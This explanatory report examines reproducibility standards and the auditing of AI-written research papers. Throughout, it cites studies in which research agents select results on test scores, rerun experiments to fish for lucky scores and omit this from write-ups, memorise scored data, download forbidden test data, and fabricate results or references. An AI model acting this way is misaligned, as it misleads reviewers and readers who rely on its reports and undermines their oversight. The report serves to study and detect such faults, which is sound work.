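AI agents could avoid some of these problems, such as missing instructions, with little effort. But they seem to be bad at listing dependencies. Malik (2026), in *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, gave three coding agents fifty programming tasks across four languages and compared the packages they declared with those the code needed. The lists often omitted needed packages or included unnecessary ones, and ordinary tests of the code didn't detect this. On identical tasks, the agents' lists overlapped by as little as 7 percent, and newer agents were no better. Running the code on a clean machine, as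 suggested in the previous section, would expose a missing package but wouldn't protect the artifact from later changes to that package.

### What a failed run shows about the claim

Of the 298 artifacts, 239 failed to reproduce their papers' results, but only 11 of those produced a result that disagreed with the paper. The other 228, or 95 percent of the failures, produced no number to compare, so they are not evidence for or against the papers' claims.

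The team could compare results in 70 cases, and 59 of them, or 84 percent, matched. The rate across the field may be lower, because researchers who package their code well may also run more careful experiments. But some of the 11 mismatches may have occurred because the team cut training off at ten hours. A match also doesn't prove a result is correct, since a rerun repeats any bug in the original code.

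An earlier study shows how much the failure rate depends on the person checking. In 2012, Christian Collberg and Todd Proebsting of the University of Arizona thought they had found a way to defeat a method in a security paper. They asked its authors for the code but got no reply. They then made requests under open-records law, and the authors' university asked for $2,263.66 to search for and release the relevant emails. After that, the two decided to measure how often computer scientists share their code.

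Collberg and Proebsting (2016), in *Repeatability in Computer Systems Research*, examined 601 papers from ACM conferences and journals. They tested only for "weak repeatability", which meant that they could get the code and build it into a runnable program. They did not check the papers' results. The study's website, the University of Arizona's *Repeatability in Computer Science*, lists the papers they excluded: those with no code behind their results, those that needed special hardware, and those whose authors they were already contacting about another paper.

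An assistant obtained the code and built it within 30 minutes for 32.3 percent of the remaining papers. The figure rose to 48.3 percent with no time limit, and to 54.0 percent when Collberg and Proebsting also counted papers whose authors said the code would build with reasonable effort. The failure rate for the same papers therefore ranged from 46 to 68 percent, depending on how long the checkers tried and whether they believed the authors.

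Many authors who refused to share their code had ordinary reasons. A student had left, three disks had crashed at once, or a company owned the code. These reasons have little bearing on whether a paper was right, but readers can't check its results without the code.

Brown University's *Examining "Reproducibility in Computer Science"* then invited anyone without a conflict of interest to retry the builds. Volunteers re-examined 36 artifacts that Collberg's group had recorded as failures, and 34 of them built. The volunteers chose which artifacts to retry and probably favoured those they expected to work, so we can't assume that nearly all the recorded failures were mistakes. But even if the 77 still unresolved were all real failures, 34 of the 113 recorded failures, or 30 percent, would have been wrong.

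AI checkers make such mistakes too. *RECLAIM* (2026) tested whether agents can reproduce machine-learning papers. One group of papers came with all the necessary artifacts, which the researchers had verified, but every agent still failed on most of the papers in that group.

Another AI checker, *PaperDoctor* (2026), had different problems with human-written and AI-written papers. For prominent papers from ICML, a large machine-learning conference, it ran 132 of 167 planned checks, but only 19 matched the reported number. For AI-written papers, 68 of 86 checks failed before any command ran; of the 18 that ran, 13 matched. It seems unlikely that six in seven of the ICML numbers it checked were wrong, so it may have run the wrong experiment in some cases.

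A discrepancy may also be too small to matter. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) used AI to rerun the published code and data of 4,452 economics articles and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78 percent) of the articles or their appendices. One wrong number in an appendix would be enough for a flag, and the article's main conclusion could still hold.

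Sometimes what an experiment measured has since changed. *The Reproducibility Revolution* (2025), an article from FICS, the Florida group's institute, describes an award-winning study of websites that broke privacy rules on cookies. When researchers tried to reproduce it, 14.9 percent of the web addresses no longer worked, so an exact rerun was impossible whether or not the original count was right.

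A method can still work when nobody can run its original code. Olszewski and colleagues cite work by Edward Raff, who tried to replicate 255 machine-learning papers by writing his own code from their descriptions, and succeeded with 62 percent. Raff tested different papers from Olszewski and colleagues, so we can't compare the rates directly. Arran Reader, a psychologist quoted in University of Stirling's *Landmark study shows data sharing key to reproducibility*, makes the same point about a check of 600 social-science papers. Failing to reproduce a finding, he says, "does not mean that it is incorrect", but the description of the analysis may be incomplete or ambiguous.

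An artifact standard would therefore need at least three verdicts: reproduced, contradicted and untested. It could still exclude untested claims, because whoever makes a claim must supply the evidence. That would be harsh on a researcher whose disks crashed in 2012, but it is more reasonable for an agent, which can rerun its experiment and submit again.

### Whether evaluation committees made a difference

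Keita and Homan also report that introducing artifact evaluation committees did not statistically significantly improve either the availability or the functionality of artifacts, but Olszewski and colleagues tested only availability. They compared the share of papers with code before 2020, when USENIX Security set up its committee, with the share from 2020 to 2022. When they randomly shuffled the data between the two periods 10,000 times, a difference as large appeared 6.8 percent of the time (p = 0.068), which they judged not significant.

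This is weak evidence that committees don't work. Only one of the four conferences, USENIX Security, had a committee during those years, so most papers in the "after" group came from conferences without one. The test also had little power. If the team shuffled ten yearly percentages, as their description suggests, there were only 120 ways to choose the three "after" years. Even the most extreme result would then have had a p-value of about 0.008, and the team had said that only values below 0.005 begin to indicate significance.

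A lower p-value wouldn't have settled the matter either, because code sharing was already rising. *Not All Those Who Share Are Lost* (Vansteenhuyse, Bols and colleagues, 2026) examined nearly 9,000 papers from the four leading security conferences and found that sharing had increased steadily since 2000.

Olszewski and colleagues lean toward the view that artifact evaluation makes code more likely to work. Artifacts that went through the USENIX committee ran more often than those that didn't, though there were too few for a statistical test. But authors chose whether to submit, and those with working code had more reason to do so. The committee may then have helped them improve it, so comparing submitted and unsubmitted artifacts mixes the two effects. Because the evaluation came after acceptance, the study also can't show what would happen if acceptance depended on the artifact.

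The 2025 study had more data because two of its conferences, ACSAC and WiSec, had run committees since 2017. At ACSAC, submitted artifacts were more likely to run than unsubmitted ones, by 7 to 54 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval). At WiSec, the interval ran from 18 points lower to 27 points higher, so there may have been no difference. Olszewski and colleagues credit ACSAC's procedure, in which authors spend a month fixing their artifacts with the reviewers' help, whereas WiSec's reviewers made one attempt and reported the outcome. This explanation is plausible, but the two intervals overlap, and authors at both conferences chose whether to take part.

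The group also tried artifacts that had earned badges. Of the 22 with a Results Reproduced badge, about two thirds still ran, about a quarter did not, and the rest needed special hardware or software. One paper had all three badges, but the only code online produced supplementary figures. Another artifact had an Available badge, but its repository was empty.

In 2025, USENIX Security began requiring authors to share their artifacts. ReproDB's *Systems vs. Security*, a comparison of artifact evaluation across conferences, finds that participation more than doubled in a year. For 2026, USENIX made acceptance conditional on a check that the artifact is available, unless authors explain why they can't share it. However, Vansteenhuyse and colleagues found that recent policy changes didn't consistently coincide with more sharing, although authors did move their artifacts to more stable hosting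 services.

Requiring authors to make their artifacts available also increased sharing more than reproduction. The conference's statistics page, *USENIX Security*, lists 142 evaluated artifacts in 2024, of which 99 earned the reproduced badge, and 394 in 2025, of which 150 earned it. The share with the badge fell from 70 to 38 percent, perhaps partly because many authors never applied for it. A rule that requires research agents only to publish their code would probably have the same effect, filling archives with artifacts that nobody has run.

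## Auditing AI-written papers with and without their code and logs

Even when a repository's code runs, it may not show how the agent reached its result. Suppose a research agent tries forty versions of method A and publishes the best one. The published code may reproduce the paper's number every time, but readers won't know that the other 39 versions existed. To find them, readers would need the agent's trace log, which records everything it ran and decided, including failed and discarded experiments.

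Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested how well an AI auditor could detect four faults in AI-written research. The auditor was right 51 percent of the time, about chance, when given only the paper, and 74 percent of the time when also given the logs and code. They concluded that journals and conferences should require both the logs and the code.

### A made-up task for two research systems

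The study covered two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which can both turn a task description into a finished paper without human help. Agent Laboratory works through a fixed series of stages, from literature review to report writing. The AI Scientist v2 explores a branching tree of experiments and develops the most promising ones.

Luo and colleagues invented a task for them. Each example is a row of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule that combines several conditions determines whether the row is accepted or rejected. For instance, the rule might require exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol. The system gets rows labelled "accept" or "reject" and has to design a program that labels new rows correctly.

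A good score on a public dataset might come from memory, because the system's language model may have seen the answers during training. A system might also choose a public dataset because it is famous, which would be hard to distinguish from choosing it because it is easy. Inventing a task let the researchers set the difficulty and know the highest score an honest method could reach.

### Easy benchmarks, leaked data and flattering metrics

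Researchers can make a method look good by testing it on easy datasets. To see whether the two systems did this, Luo and colleagues made 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, gave them random names and asked each system to choose four. The systems also saw the best previous score on each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones.

Agent Laboratory ignored difficulty when choosing datasets. In 82 percent of the 945 runs in which it made a choice, it picked the first four on the list, whatever they were. The AI Scientist v2 favored easy datasets. The easiest of five difficulty levels accounted for 47 percent of its choices, compared with 18 percent when the researchers left out the previous scores. But a high previous score is harder to beat, so these choices would not necessarily have made its own methods look better. For this test, the researchers looked only at The AI Scientist v2's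 plans, and only 350 of 1,000 plans named any datasets.

Data leakage occurs when test examples influence training, which makes a method look better than it is. To detect it, the researchers flipped 20 or 30 percent of the test labels at random. A program that had learned the hidden rule perfectly would score 80 or 70 percent, so a higher score would suggest the system had used the test labels. Agent Laboratory exceeded this limit in one of 20 runs, by one percentage point. The AI Scientist v2 exceeded it in five of 20 runs and reported a perfect score in three of those.

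In these cases, the systems had tested their methods on part of the data or on new data they had generated themselves, and none of the cases turned out to be leakage. Some of the papers did not mention the change of data, so anyone reading them would assume that the perfect score came from the dataset the system was told to use. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), a test of honesty in research agents, cites log analyses that found that other systems had similarly generated placeholder data after a failed run and reported results as if the analysis had worked.

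For the third fault, misuse of metrics, Luo and colleagues defined two equally reasonable measures of accuracy. One gives more weight to rows with many different shapes, and the other to rows with many different colours. They then mislabelled some test rows so that one measure came out lower than the other. A system that chooses metrics to make its results look better would report only the higher one.

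Neither system consistently reported both measures. When the instructions listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which the colour measure gave the better result. When the colour measure came first, it usually reported both. The AI Scientist v2 reported both in 22 of 40 runs, but in 16 it reported neither and chose its own measures. These choices look careless, but they don't suggest an attempt to inflate the results.

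### How an internal reward leads to selective reporting

The fourth fault is choosing which result to report after seeing the test scores, and both systems did badly on it. Machine-learning researchers normally train on one part of their data, compare versions of a method on a second part (the validation set), and use a third (the test set) only once, to measure the version they have chosen. If they compare versions on the test set instead, the chosen version's score will be too high, as it was for the luckiest of the twenty runs in the first section.

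Both systems have an internal reward, a scoring step used to choose which experiments to pursue. Agent Laboratory gives each finished experiment a score between 0 and 1 and builds on the highest-scoring one. The AI Scientist v2 compares several experiments at once and picks one to develop or report. In both, the scoring step has access to the test results, so an experiment with a lucky test score is more likely to survive. The paper then presents that test score as though the system had measured it once, at the end. This can happen even if the program contains no instruction to hide anything.

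To confirm that test scores affected the choice, Luo and colleagues took five experiments from each of 20 projects. In each project, the five ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then reversed only the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. A system that ignored the test scores would have picked the same experiments as before.

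Across 200 trials, Agent Laboratory chose the top-ranked experiment 78.5 percent of the time before the test scores were reversed and 43.5 percent afterward. For The AI Scientist v2, the rate fell from 82 to 31.5 percent. After the reversal, that system chose the bottom-ranked experiment, which then had the best test score, 49 percent of the time, up from zero.

The reversal gave some candidates an excellent validation score and a terrible test score, which might lead a careful researcher to suspect a mistake and prefer a different experiment. The trials therefore show that test scores influence what the systems select, but not how much this inflates the results in their papers.

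Developers can prevent this fault by keeping the test labels away from the agent until it has committed to a method. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) recommends such held-out tests as a default. It tested two leading agents by having them build a program from scratch and then improve its score. One agent avoided changes that would work only on the data at hand, even when this meant a lower score. The other memorised the rows it was scored on, and would have looked better to a reader who saw only the final scores.

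### What the auditor caught

For the audit, Luo and colleagues assembled 200 projects for each fault, half with the fault and half without. When a fault was rare, they added it by hand. For example, they created a leak by changing the code so that the training data included the test data, and editing the logs to match.

The auditor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model from Google. It always received the task description, the paper and a list of warning signs, and in half of the audits it also received the logs and code. Its task was to determine whether the fault was present.

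| Fault | Accuracy, paper only | Accuracy, with logs and code | Faulty projects caught | Sound projects wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convenient benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 67% → 87% | 52% → 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 47% → 83% | 56% → 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 42% → 76% | 44% → 29% |
| Selection on test scores | 53.5% | 70.0% | 32% → 67% | 25% → 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 47% → 78% | 44% → 30% |

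Accuracy is the share of verdicts that were correct. The study also reports F1, which combines precision (P, the share of flagged projects that really have the fault) with recall (R, the share of faulty projects that the auditor flags). F1 is 2PR/(P + R), so it is high only when both are high. Access to the logs and code raised F1 from 0.48 to 0.75, which is only modestly better than the 0.67 that an auditor would have scored by flagging every project.

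The code and logs clearly helped with all four faults. For selection on test scores, the auditor caught twice as many cases but did not raise fewer false alarms. Its instructions may also have made this fault easier to detect than it would be in practice. They listed a test score well above the training and validation scores as a warning sign, and the researchers had created that same gap by reversing the numbers. The gap would usually be much smaller when an agent picks the luckiest of many similar runs.

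### What an error rate of 26 percent means for an overseer

Half of the projects in the study had the fault. If a conference received 1,000 papers and only 100 had it, the auditor would catch 78 of those and wrongly flag 270 of the 900 sound papers, at the overall rates in the table. Only 22 percent of the flagged papers would be faulty, so the conference could not reject papers based on a flag alone.

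The conference could still use the auditor to decide which papers to read closely. About 3 percent of the unflagged papers would have the fault, compared with 10 percent of all papers. If a close reading takes 13 hours, the average that SC's reviewers reported for one artifact, reading the 348 flagged papers would take about 4,500 hours, instead of 13,000 for all of them. It would have to accept missing 22 faulty papers.

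This calculation covers only one fault. If the auditor's mistakes on different faults are independent, a conference that checked for all four would wrongly flag about three quarters of completely sound papers at least once.

Authors need a chance to answer an audit before anyone acts on it, because false alarms can hurt them. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) recounts how the organisers of an AI-assisted effort to reproduce ICML 2026 papers had to withdraw a claim that one paper was wrong, because the reproduction had compared running times in different units.

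The verdict also depends on which auditor the conference uses. Alfaqeeh and colleagues re-examined a benchmark in which an AI judge had passed only 21 of 135 agent-written submissions on integrity. They gave 30 of the submissions to a second judge, built on a different company's model, and it passed twice as many as the first.

Newer auditors make fewer mistakes, at least on narrower questions. In *ReproBridge* (2026), two people checked 818 outcomes from attempts to reproduce machine-learning papers and found 39 invalid. With access to records of what had run, OpenAI's Codex caught 31 of the 39 and Anthropic's Claude caught 24, and each wrongly flagged four of the 779 valid outcomes. But these auditors only had to decide whether a measurement was genuine. That is easier to settle from records than whether a researcher chose a benchmark for good reasons.

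### Do the logs help, or the code?

Luo and colleagues attribute the improvement on benchmarks, metrics and selection mainly to the logs, and say that the code helps further, especially with leakage. But they gave the auditor either both the logs and the code or neither, so their figures can't show how much each contributed.

The final code should be enough to detect some faults. If a program trains on test data, the lines that split the data will usually show it, and the auditor improved most at detecting this kind of leakage. Code can also show that a program computed two metrics when the paper reports one, unless the agent deleted the second calculation. The paper already names the benchmark datasets the agent used, and the log adds the agent's reasons for choosing them.

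Selection is different because an ordinary artifact would contain only the winning experiment. For this fault, the auditor's instructions included the code and logs of every configuration the system had tried. The best argument for requiring logs is therefore that nobody can compare the published run with discarded runs that are missing. This logical point would hold even if the auditor's scores had been lower.

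An AI auditor that has only code can also do poorly. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), an auditor read solutions to scientific programming problems without running any tests. In one setting it flagged 88 percent of the defective programs, but also 69 percent of the correct ones. It sometimes objected that a program written for one step of a problem did not solve the whole problem.

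*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) came closer to comparing code with logs. Eight people each had an hour to find errors that the researchers had planted in an agent-written paper about predicting the effects of protein mutations. Four got the paper and code, and found an average of 0.25 planted errors. The other four also got the agent's full history and an AI assistant to search it, and found an average of 3.5. The groups were tiny, and we can't tell how much of the difference came from the history and how much from the assistant.

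The history did reveal that the research agent had downloaded test data it was supposed to avoid, a problem nobody had planted. An audit agent traced some saved predictions back to the download and identified the round of research in which it happened. The team then restored an earlier checkpoint, blocked the download and reran the later rounds. Someone with only the final program might have seen it load a file of predictions without knowing where they came from.

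### Newer agents still pick favourable results

Luo and colleagues tested two systems from 2025 on a single task, so their findings might not apply to newer agents. But selective reporting has continued. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to invent a better way of training language models. When their ideas didn't work, both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look like an improvement.

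The transcripts showed that both models recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some metrics, while Sol's left them out.

Statistical research has the same problem. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four leading agents simulated data that contained no real effects. A sound test should report a significant effect in such data about 5 percent of the time. When the researchers asked for a compelling finding, the agents reported one 54 to 98 percent of the time, depending on the agent.

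That request encourages an agent to search, but agents also report too many false findings under neutral instructions. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), four agents looked for ways to predict investment returns. They reported success in 16 to 44 percent of samples that contained nothing to predict, compared with 8 percent for a standard statistical test that corrects for multiple comparisons. Telling the agents which significance level to use reduced false findings but also made them miss more real ones.

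Not every agent behaves this way. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) examined all the code and raw model output behind two agent-written papers and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents had started with more marketable claims but dropped them in favour of negative results. This could be established only because the full record was available, so requiring logs would also help honest authors.

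### What a rule on logs would have to specify

A conference that asked for "the logs" might not get a complete record. Ding and colleagues point out that a typical agent's workflow doesn't record the comparisons the agent silently discards. *Conformal Kelly* (2026), a finance paper that used an agent to search for the best settings, discloses that the agent scored about 200 configurations. Its results file lists only 47, and most of the others were quick trials within a larger experiment. Someone who corrected for 47 attempts would underestimate how much luck could have contributed to the result. A useful rule would require the software that computes the scores to record every one automatically, so that the agent doesn't decide what to keep.

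The record also has to be easy to search. Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from each of three research systems, falsified half of them and asked AI auditors to find the false ones. The best auditor reached an F1 of 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's log, which links each claim to the analysis behind it, but only 0.268 with the report alone.

Auditors did worse with the logs of the other two systems, even when those logs contained the evidence. In one case, the researchers had removed a warning that the agent had chosen and evaluated its model on the same data. All three auditors missed the omission because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments. The comparison may favour DiscoveryAgent, since that system's developers ran it. It also tested only whether claims matched the log, so a faithful report of a badly designed experiment would have passed.

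Logs are also easy to forge. When Luo and colleagues planted leaks, they edited the logs by hand to match the altered code, and a dishonest author could delete 39 failed runs just as easily. An outside party could make forgery harder by keeping signed counts of runs. Routinely including failed experiments in the research package would make gaps easier to notice, but it would still depend on the author's honesty.

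Some selection leaves no trace in the log. An agent can notice in the data that teenagers seem to respond more strongly to a policy than adults, then run a single test on teenagers. The log will contain one analysis and no discarded runs, even though the agent chose its hypothesis to fit the data.

Gunsilius and colleagues propose to detect this by running the agent again. They reset it, give it many random subsets of the data and record how often it chooses the same analysis. They then check whether it chooses that analysis more often on subsets where the analysis looks at least as favourable as it originally did than across all subsets. If it does so twice as often, then by Bayes' rule the corrected p-value is about twice the reported one, so a significant p-value of 0.03 becomes an insignificant 0.06.

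On data from a study of immigration and support for welfare, one agent, GPT-6-Luna, explicitly tried to restrain its own search but was still 2.42 times as likely to choose an analysis when the result was significant. In simulations, a correction lowered the rate of false findings to near 5 percent.

The method works without a log, but it requires many runs of an agent that behaves reasonably consistently. It also requires the same model to be available when someone checks the paper. Luo and colleagues had to run The AI Scientist v2 with OpenAI's o3-mini because Anthropic had retired the system's original coding model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

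## Agent research with working code that reviewers still rejected

A research agent can share its code, report its results honestly and still do research that experts reject. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes two examples. Researchers from Princeton University, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but were not yet public. The agents did nearly all the engineering unaided and supplied code to reproduce every result. Reviewers who had written the original papers rejected both of the agents' papers.

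### Six days and $3,000 for an open question

The researchers call their method shadow evaluation. An agent works on the same question as a human team without seeing the team's paper, and members of the team then review the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. Because the team's findings weren't public, the agent couldn't have looked them up or learned them in training. The reviewers had spent months on the question, so they knew it far better than most conference reviewers would.

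One question was about personas, the stable patterns in how a language model behaves. The agent had to find out whether a persona can be described as a position in a space of traits, such as formality or caution, and whether it can be controlled by changing the model's weights, the numbers learned in training.

The other was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, such as medical records. Its accuracy can drop without warning when new data differs from the examples it was given. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy drops but not when the data changes harmlessly. The alarm also had to use something specific to this kind of model.

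Both runs used Claude Opus 4.8, a language model from Anthropic, inside OpenClaw, a general-purpose program that lets a model run commands and delegate work. Each agent had $3,000 to spend on the language model, separate credit for GPUs, and five days, which the researchers later extended to six. The researchers also fixed a bug in OpenClaw and asked for more readable drafts. The agents dealt with almost everything else, including four rented GPU machines that kept crashing because a system directory was missing. Before the experiment, nine of 11 colleagues predicted that an agent would get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve.

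### Why the reviewers rejected both papers

| | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

David Africa, who co-wrote the original personas paper, objected most to how the agent had chosen and measured traits. The agent trained a model on text typical of a trait, such as cheerfulness, and then counted how many of the model's words came from a list for that trait. Africa called this measure "weak and potentially circular", since a model could score well just by picking up the vocabulary. The agent had also picked its five main traits by hand, and the results didn't extend to a set of ten. When the agent gave a rival technique the same capacity, changing the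 weights had no advantage, so Africa couldn't see what the method was for.

The TabPFN agent tested six signals from inside the model, found that none beat existing methods, and concluded that no useful signal exists. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "proof by example". Six failures are weak evidence for that conclusion, because even if the agent had picked the six at random from all possible signals, the result would be compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with up to 39 percent of them working.

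Nguyen did not dispute the experiments. He agreed, from his own work, that the signals the agent tested don't work. A rerun would therefore have correctly reproduced the negative results, but the paper's main conclusion would still have been unjustified.

The agent also proposed an alarm that doesn't look inside the model. Nguyen thought it was either an existing method or part of one. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data but only 0.60 on real ones.

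### Would a runnable artifact have exposed the failures?

The researchers studied the logs and identified five kinds of failure. To see what an artifact standard would have added, suppose the agents' code works on anyone's computer and regenerates every number in both papers.

The agents had poor judgment about what a top conference would publish. Both relied heavily on small, artificial or hand-picked data. Rerunning the code on the same data would give the same numbers, so it would not reveal the problem. A critic with the code could replace the word lists with human ratings or add other traits, but that would be a new experiment.

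But the code could have answered one of Nguyen's questions. The paper's main text and appendix described the alarm differently, and he couldn't tell which version had produced a table of results. He also asked why the agent had written its own version of a rival method when the original code was public. Rerunning the code would only have repeated the comparison with the agent's version, which may be weaker than the original.

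The agents also lacked creativity in responding to problems. In 15 rounds of self-review, none of their AI reviewers recommended acceptance. These reviewers raised many of the objections that Africa and Nguyen later made, including that the agents drew a general conclusion from a few failed signals. The agents usually responded by adding caveats or narrowing their claims instead of designing a better experiment. Africa noticed the hypotheses becoming "narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded each one. An artifact standard might encourage this, because a narrow claim is easier to reproduce than an ambitious one.

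The agents also failed to go back and start again. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours. It had about 110 hours left before the original deadline, but never looked for a different solution. A reviewer who runs the final code can't tell which ideas the agent should have tried, but can see from the log when it gave up on each idea and how little evidence it had. The researchers admit that their rules may have contributed, since the rules required a paper and gave the agent no way to report failure.

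The agents also managed time and money badly. Both left more than half of their language-model budget unspent, and the personas agent settled on a method after five hours, though it had planned 42 hours of exploration. Rerunning the code wouldn't reveal any of this, but a reader can see the size of the experiments in the code or the paper. An unspent budget doesn't make a finding wrong, but it makes experiments that were too small harder to excuse.

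Finally, the agents stopped following instructions. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. Anyone can catch that by counting pages. One agent never used a paid AI review that the researchers had told it to get, and a reader could learn that only from the log.

The logs also showed problems that did not appear in the final papers. Helper agents invented or misrepresented results on five occasions, but the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught all five. In one run, the agent saved an access token, which works like a password, in its code repository. If a standard requires agents to publish their repositories, someone should scan them for such secrets first.

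### A second model, and the limits of two cases

To check whether OpenClaw had held the first agent back, the researchers repeated the TabPFN task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's coding agent. Sol used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money testing hypotheses before it began to scale up its best candidate. Its experiments were again too small, and it made no new contribution. But it found a dataset with real changes to test on, recorded its hypotheses in advance, and reported a negative result.

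This makes it less likely that the failures were specific to one model or program. But two research questions are too few to show how often agents fail, and the researchers chose questions that required more creativity than much AI research does. The human teams also had months to work and used far more GPU time.

The reviewers weren't neutral either. They knew that an AI had written the papers, they had answered the same questions in their own way, and they were co-authors of the study. Africa complained that the agent's paper missed the point of his own, though he said he would leave that comment out of a real review. The Princeton team says that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, which could have influenced how they interpreted the logs. Still, the main objections don't depend on who made them, since anyone who reads the papers can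 see that a few failed signals don't rule out all others.

Outsiders can check some of this. The researchers published both expert reviews in full, along with survey responses, repositories and logs. For the personas run, they describe how the agent dropped its planned main finding after an early test, and how a later comparison overturned the claim that had replaced it. The final code alone would not show how much the paper's argument had changed. Less evidence is available for the agent's TabPFN paper, which got the lower score. The researchers withheld that paper and the detailed logs because the original TabPFN paper was still unpublished.

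### Which overstatements a rerun would catch

The agents in those two runs were candid about their weak results. But Owen and Bye explain how the write-ups by the two agents that Epoch AI asked to invent a training method made the work look better than it was.

Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. The method had to be for post-training, the training a language model gets after its initial training. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method invented by people, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent's model had been trained on the SDPO paper.

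On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain over the baseline, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the figure fell to 15 percent. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Whether a rerun would expose the exaggerations depends on what the checker runs:

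| Overstatement | Score the saved model again | Train again with new random seeds | Train again without the new mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting the luckiest of several near-identical runs as progress | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Presenting a mechanism that does little as the reason for a gain | Missed | Missed if another part of the method produces the gain | Caught |
| Presenting an existing technique as new | Missed | Missed | Missed |

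Scoring the saved model again is the check that needs the least compute, but it would confirm the inflated number because the saved model came from a lucky training run. Training several new models with the same code would show that the high score doesn't repeat and, if the checker records the time, that Sol's method is slow. This takes much more compute, although the checker would have to train only the final method and the baseline, not everything the agent tried.

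Both agents described in detail mechanisms that did little. A checker could discover this by removing the mechanism and training again, which researchers call an ablation. An ordinary reproduction script wouldn't do that because it only regenerates the numbers the author chose to report, so a standard would have to require the ablation separately.

Rerunning code would not show that a technique is old. Both agents barely acknowledged earlier work, even when their own reasoning showed that they had relied on it. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, got the best score in the test by building on a partial reconstruction of SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO, but Owen and Bye found that it had searched the provided code for that name. A successful rerun would confirm Astra's score, but a reader would need the log or a good knowledge of the field to recognise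 where the method came from.

### How common these faults are in 117 agent-written papers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, looked for similar faults in a larger sample. They had three coding agents write 39 papers each, covering 13 areas of computer science, at about $9 per paper. Two of the researchers then compared every paper with its code, logs and results.

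| Agent | Paper doesn't match its files | False references | Experiments too small | Departed from its plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 5% | 8% | 41% | 21% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 31% | 36% | 26% | 18% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 77% | 72% | 82% | 33% |

Not everything in the first two columns was invented, although Zhang and colleagues group them under "fabricated results". They also counted papers that described a component missing from the code or gave different settings from those the agent had used. A "false" reference could be a real paper with the wrong bibliographic details. The percentages in the first column work out to 44 of the 117 papers, or 38 percent, so at most that many had invented results. Some clearly did, since Kimi Code made up experimental results and reported scores for baselines it had never run.

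An artifact standard would catch mismatches between papers and their files in most of Kimi Code's work. It would barely affect Codex, whose papers matched their files in 37 of 39 cases. Yet 16 of Codex's papers relied on experiments that were too small, such as those using one small dataset or a single random seed. Many were openly labeled as pilot studies. All three agents also tended to compare their methods with old baselines, even when their papers cited newer ones, and rerunning the code would repeat the same easy comparisons.

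Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a top conference. They based this on AI reviews and their own inspection, which focused on honesty rather than novelty. Still, their verdict suggests that Codex's good record-keeping was not enough to produce good research.

More computing power didn't help either. When Codex repeated the work in eight of the areas on eight newer GPUs instead of one older one, its average review score fell from 4.51 to 4.26 out of 10. This suggests that the experiments were small mainly because of poor planning.

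An AI reviewer that saw only the papers gave Claude Code's an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as the 5.42 it gave human submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Other AI reviewers, which could also see the code and logs, scored Claude Code's papers 0.85 points lower on average. They also used different models and instructions, so access to the files may not explain the whole drop. The first reviewer was also poor at judging human papers. It rated accepted ICLR papers only 0.25 points above rejected ones, while human reviewers put them 1.52 points apart.

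One way to avoid rewarding a matching result too much is to grade the experiment separately. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) did this in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, where they trained an agent to recreate figures from published papers without seeing the originals. An AI judge scored each attempt from 0 to 1 on five criteria and averaged the scores. The criteria were how closely the new figure matched the original, whether the results supported the paper's claim, whether the experiment tested what the paper described, how well the agent used its computing budget, and whether it behaved honestly. An attempt that matched the figure perfectly but scored 0 on the other four criteria would get 0.2.

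In that setting, the published paper already describes the experiment the agent should run. When an agent writes a new paper, no such description exists, so a checker grading the design first has to work out what experiment the claim requires. Africa and Nguyen could do that because they had already spent months on the same questions.

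## Speed records by AI agents and the tests they exploited

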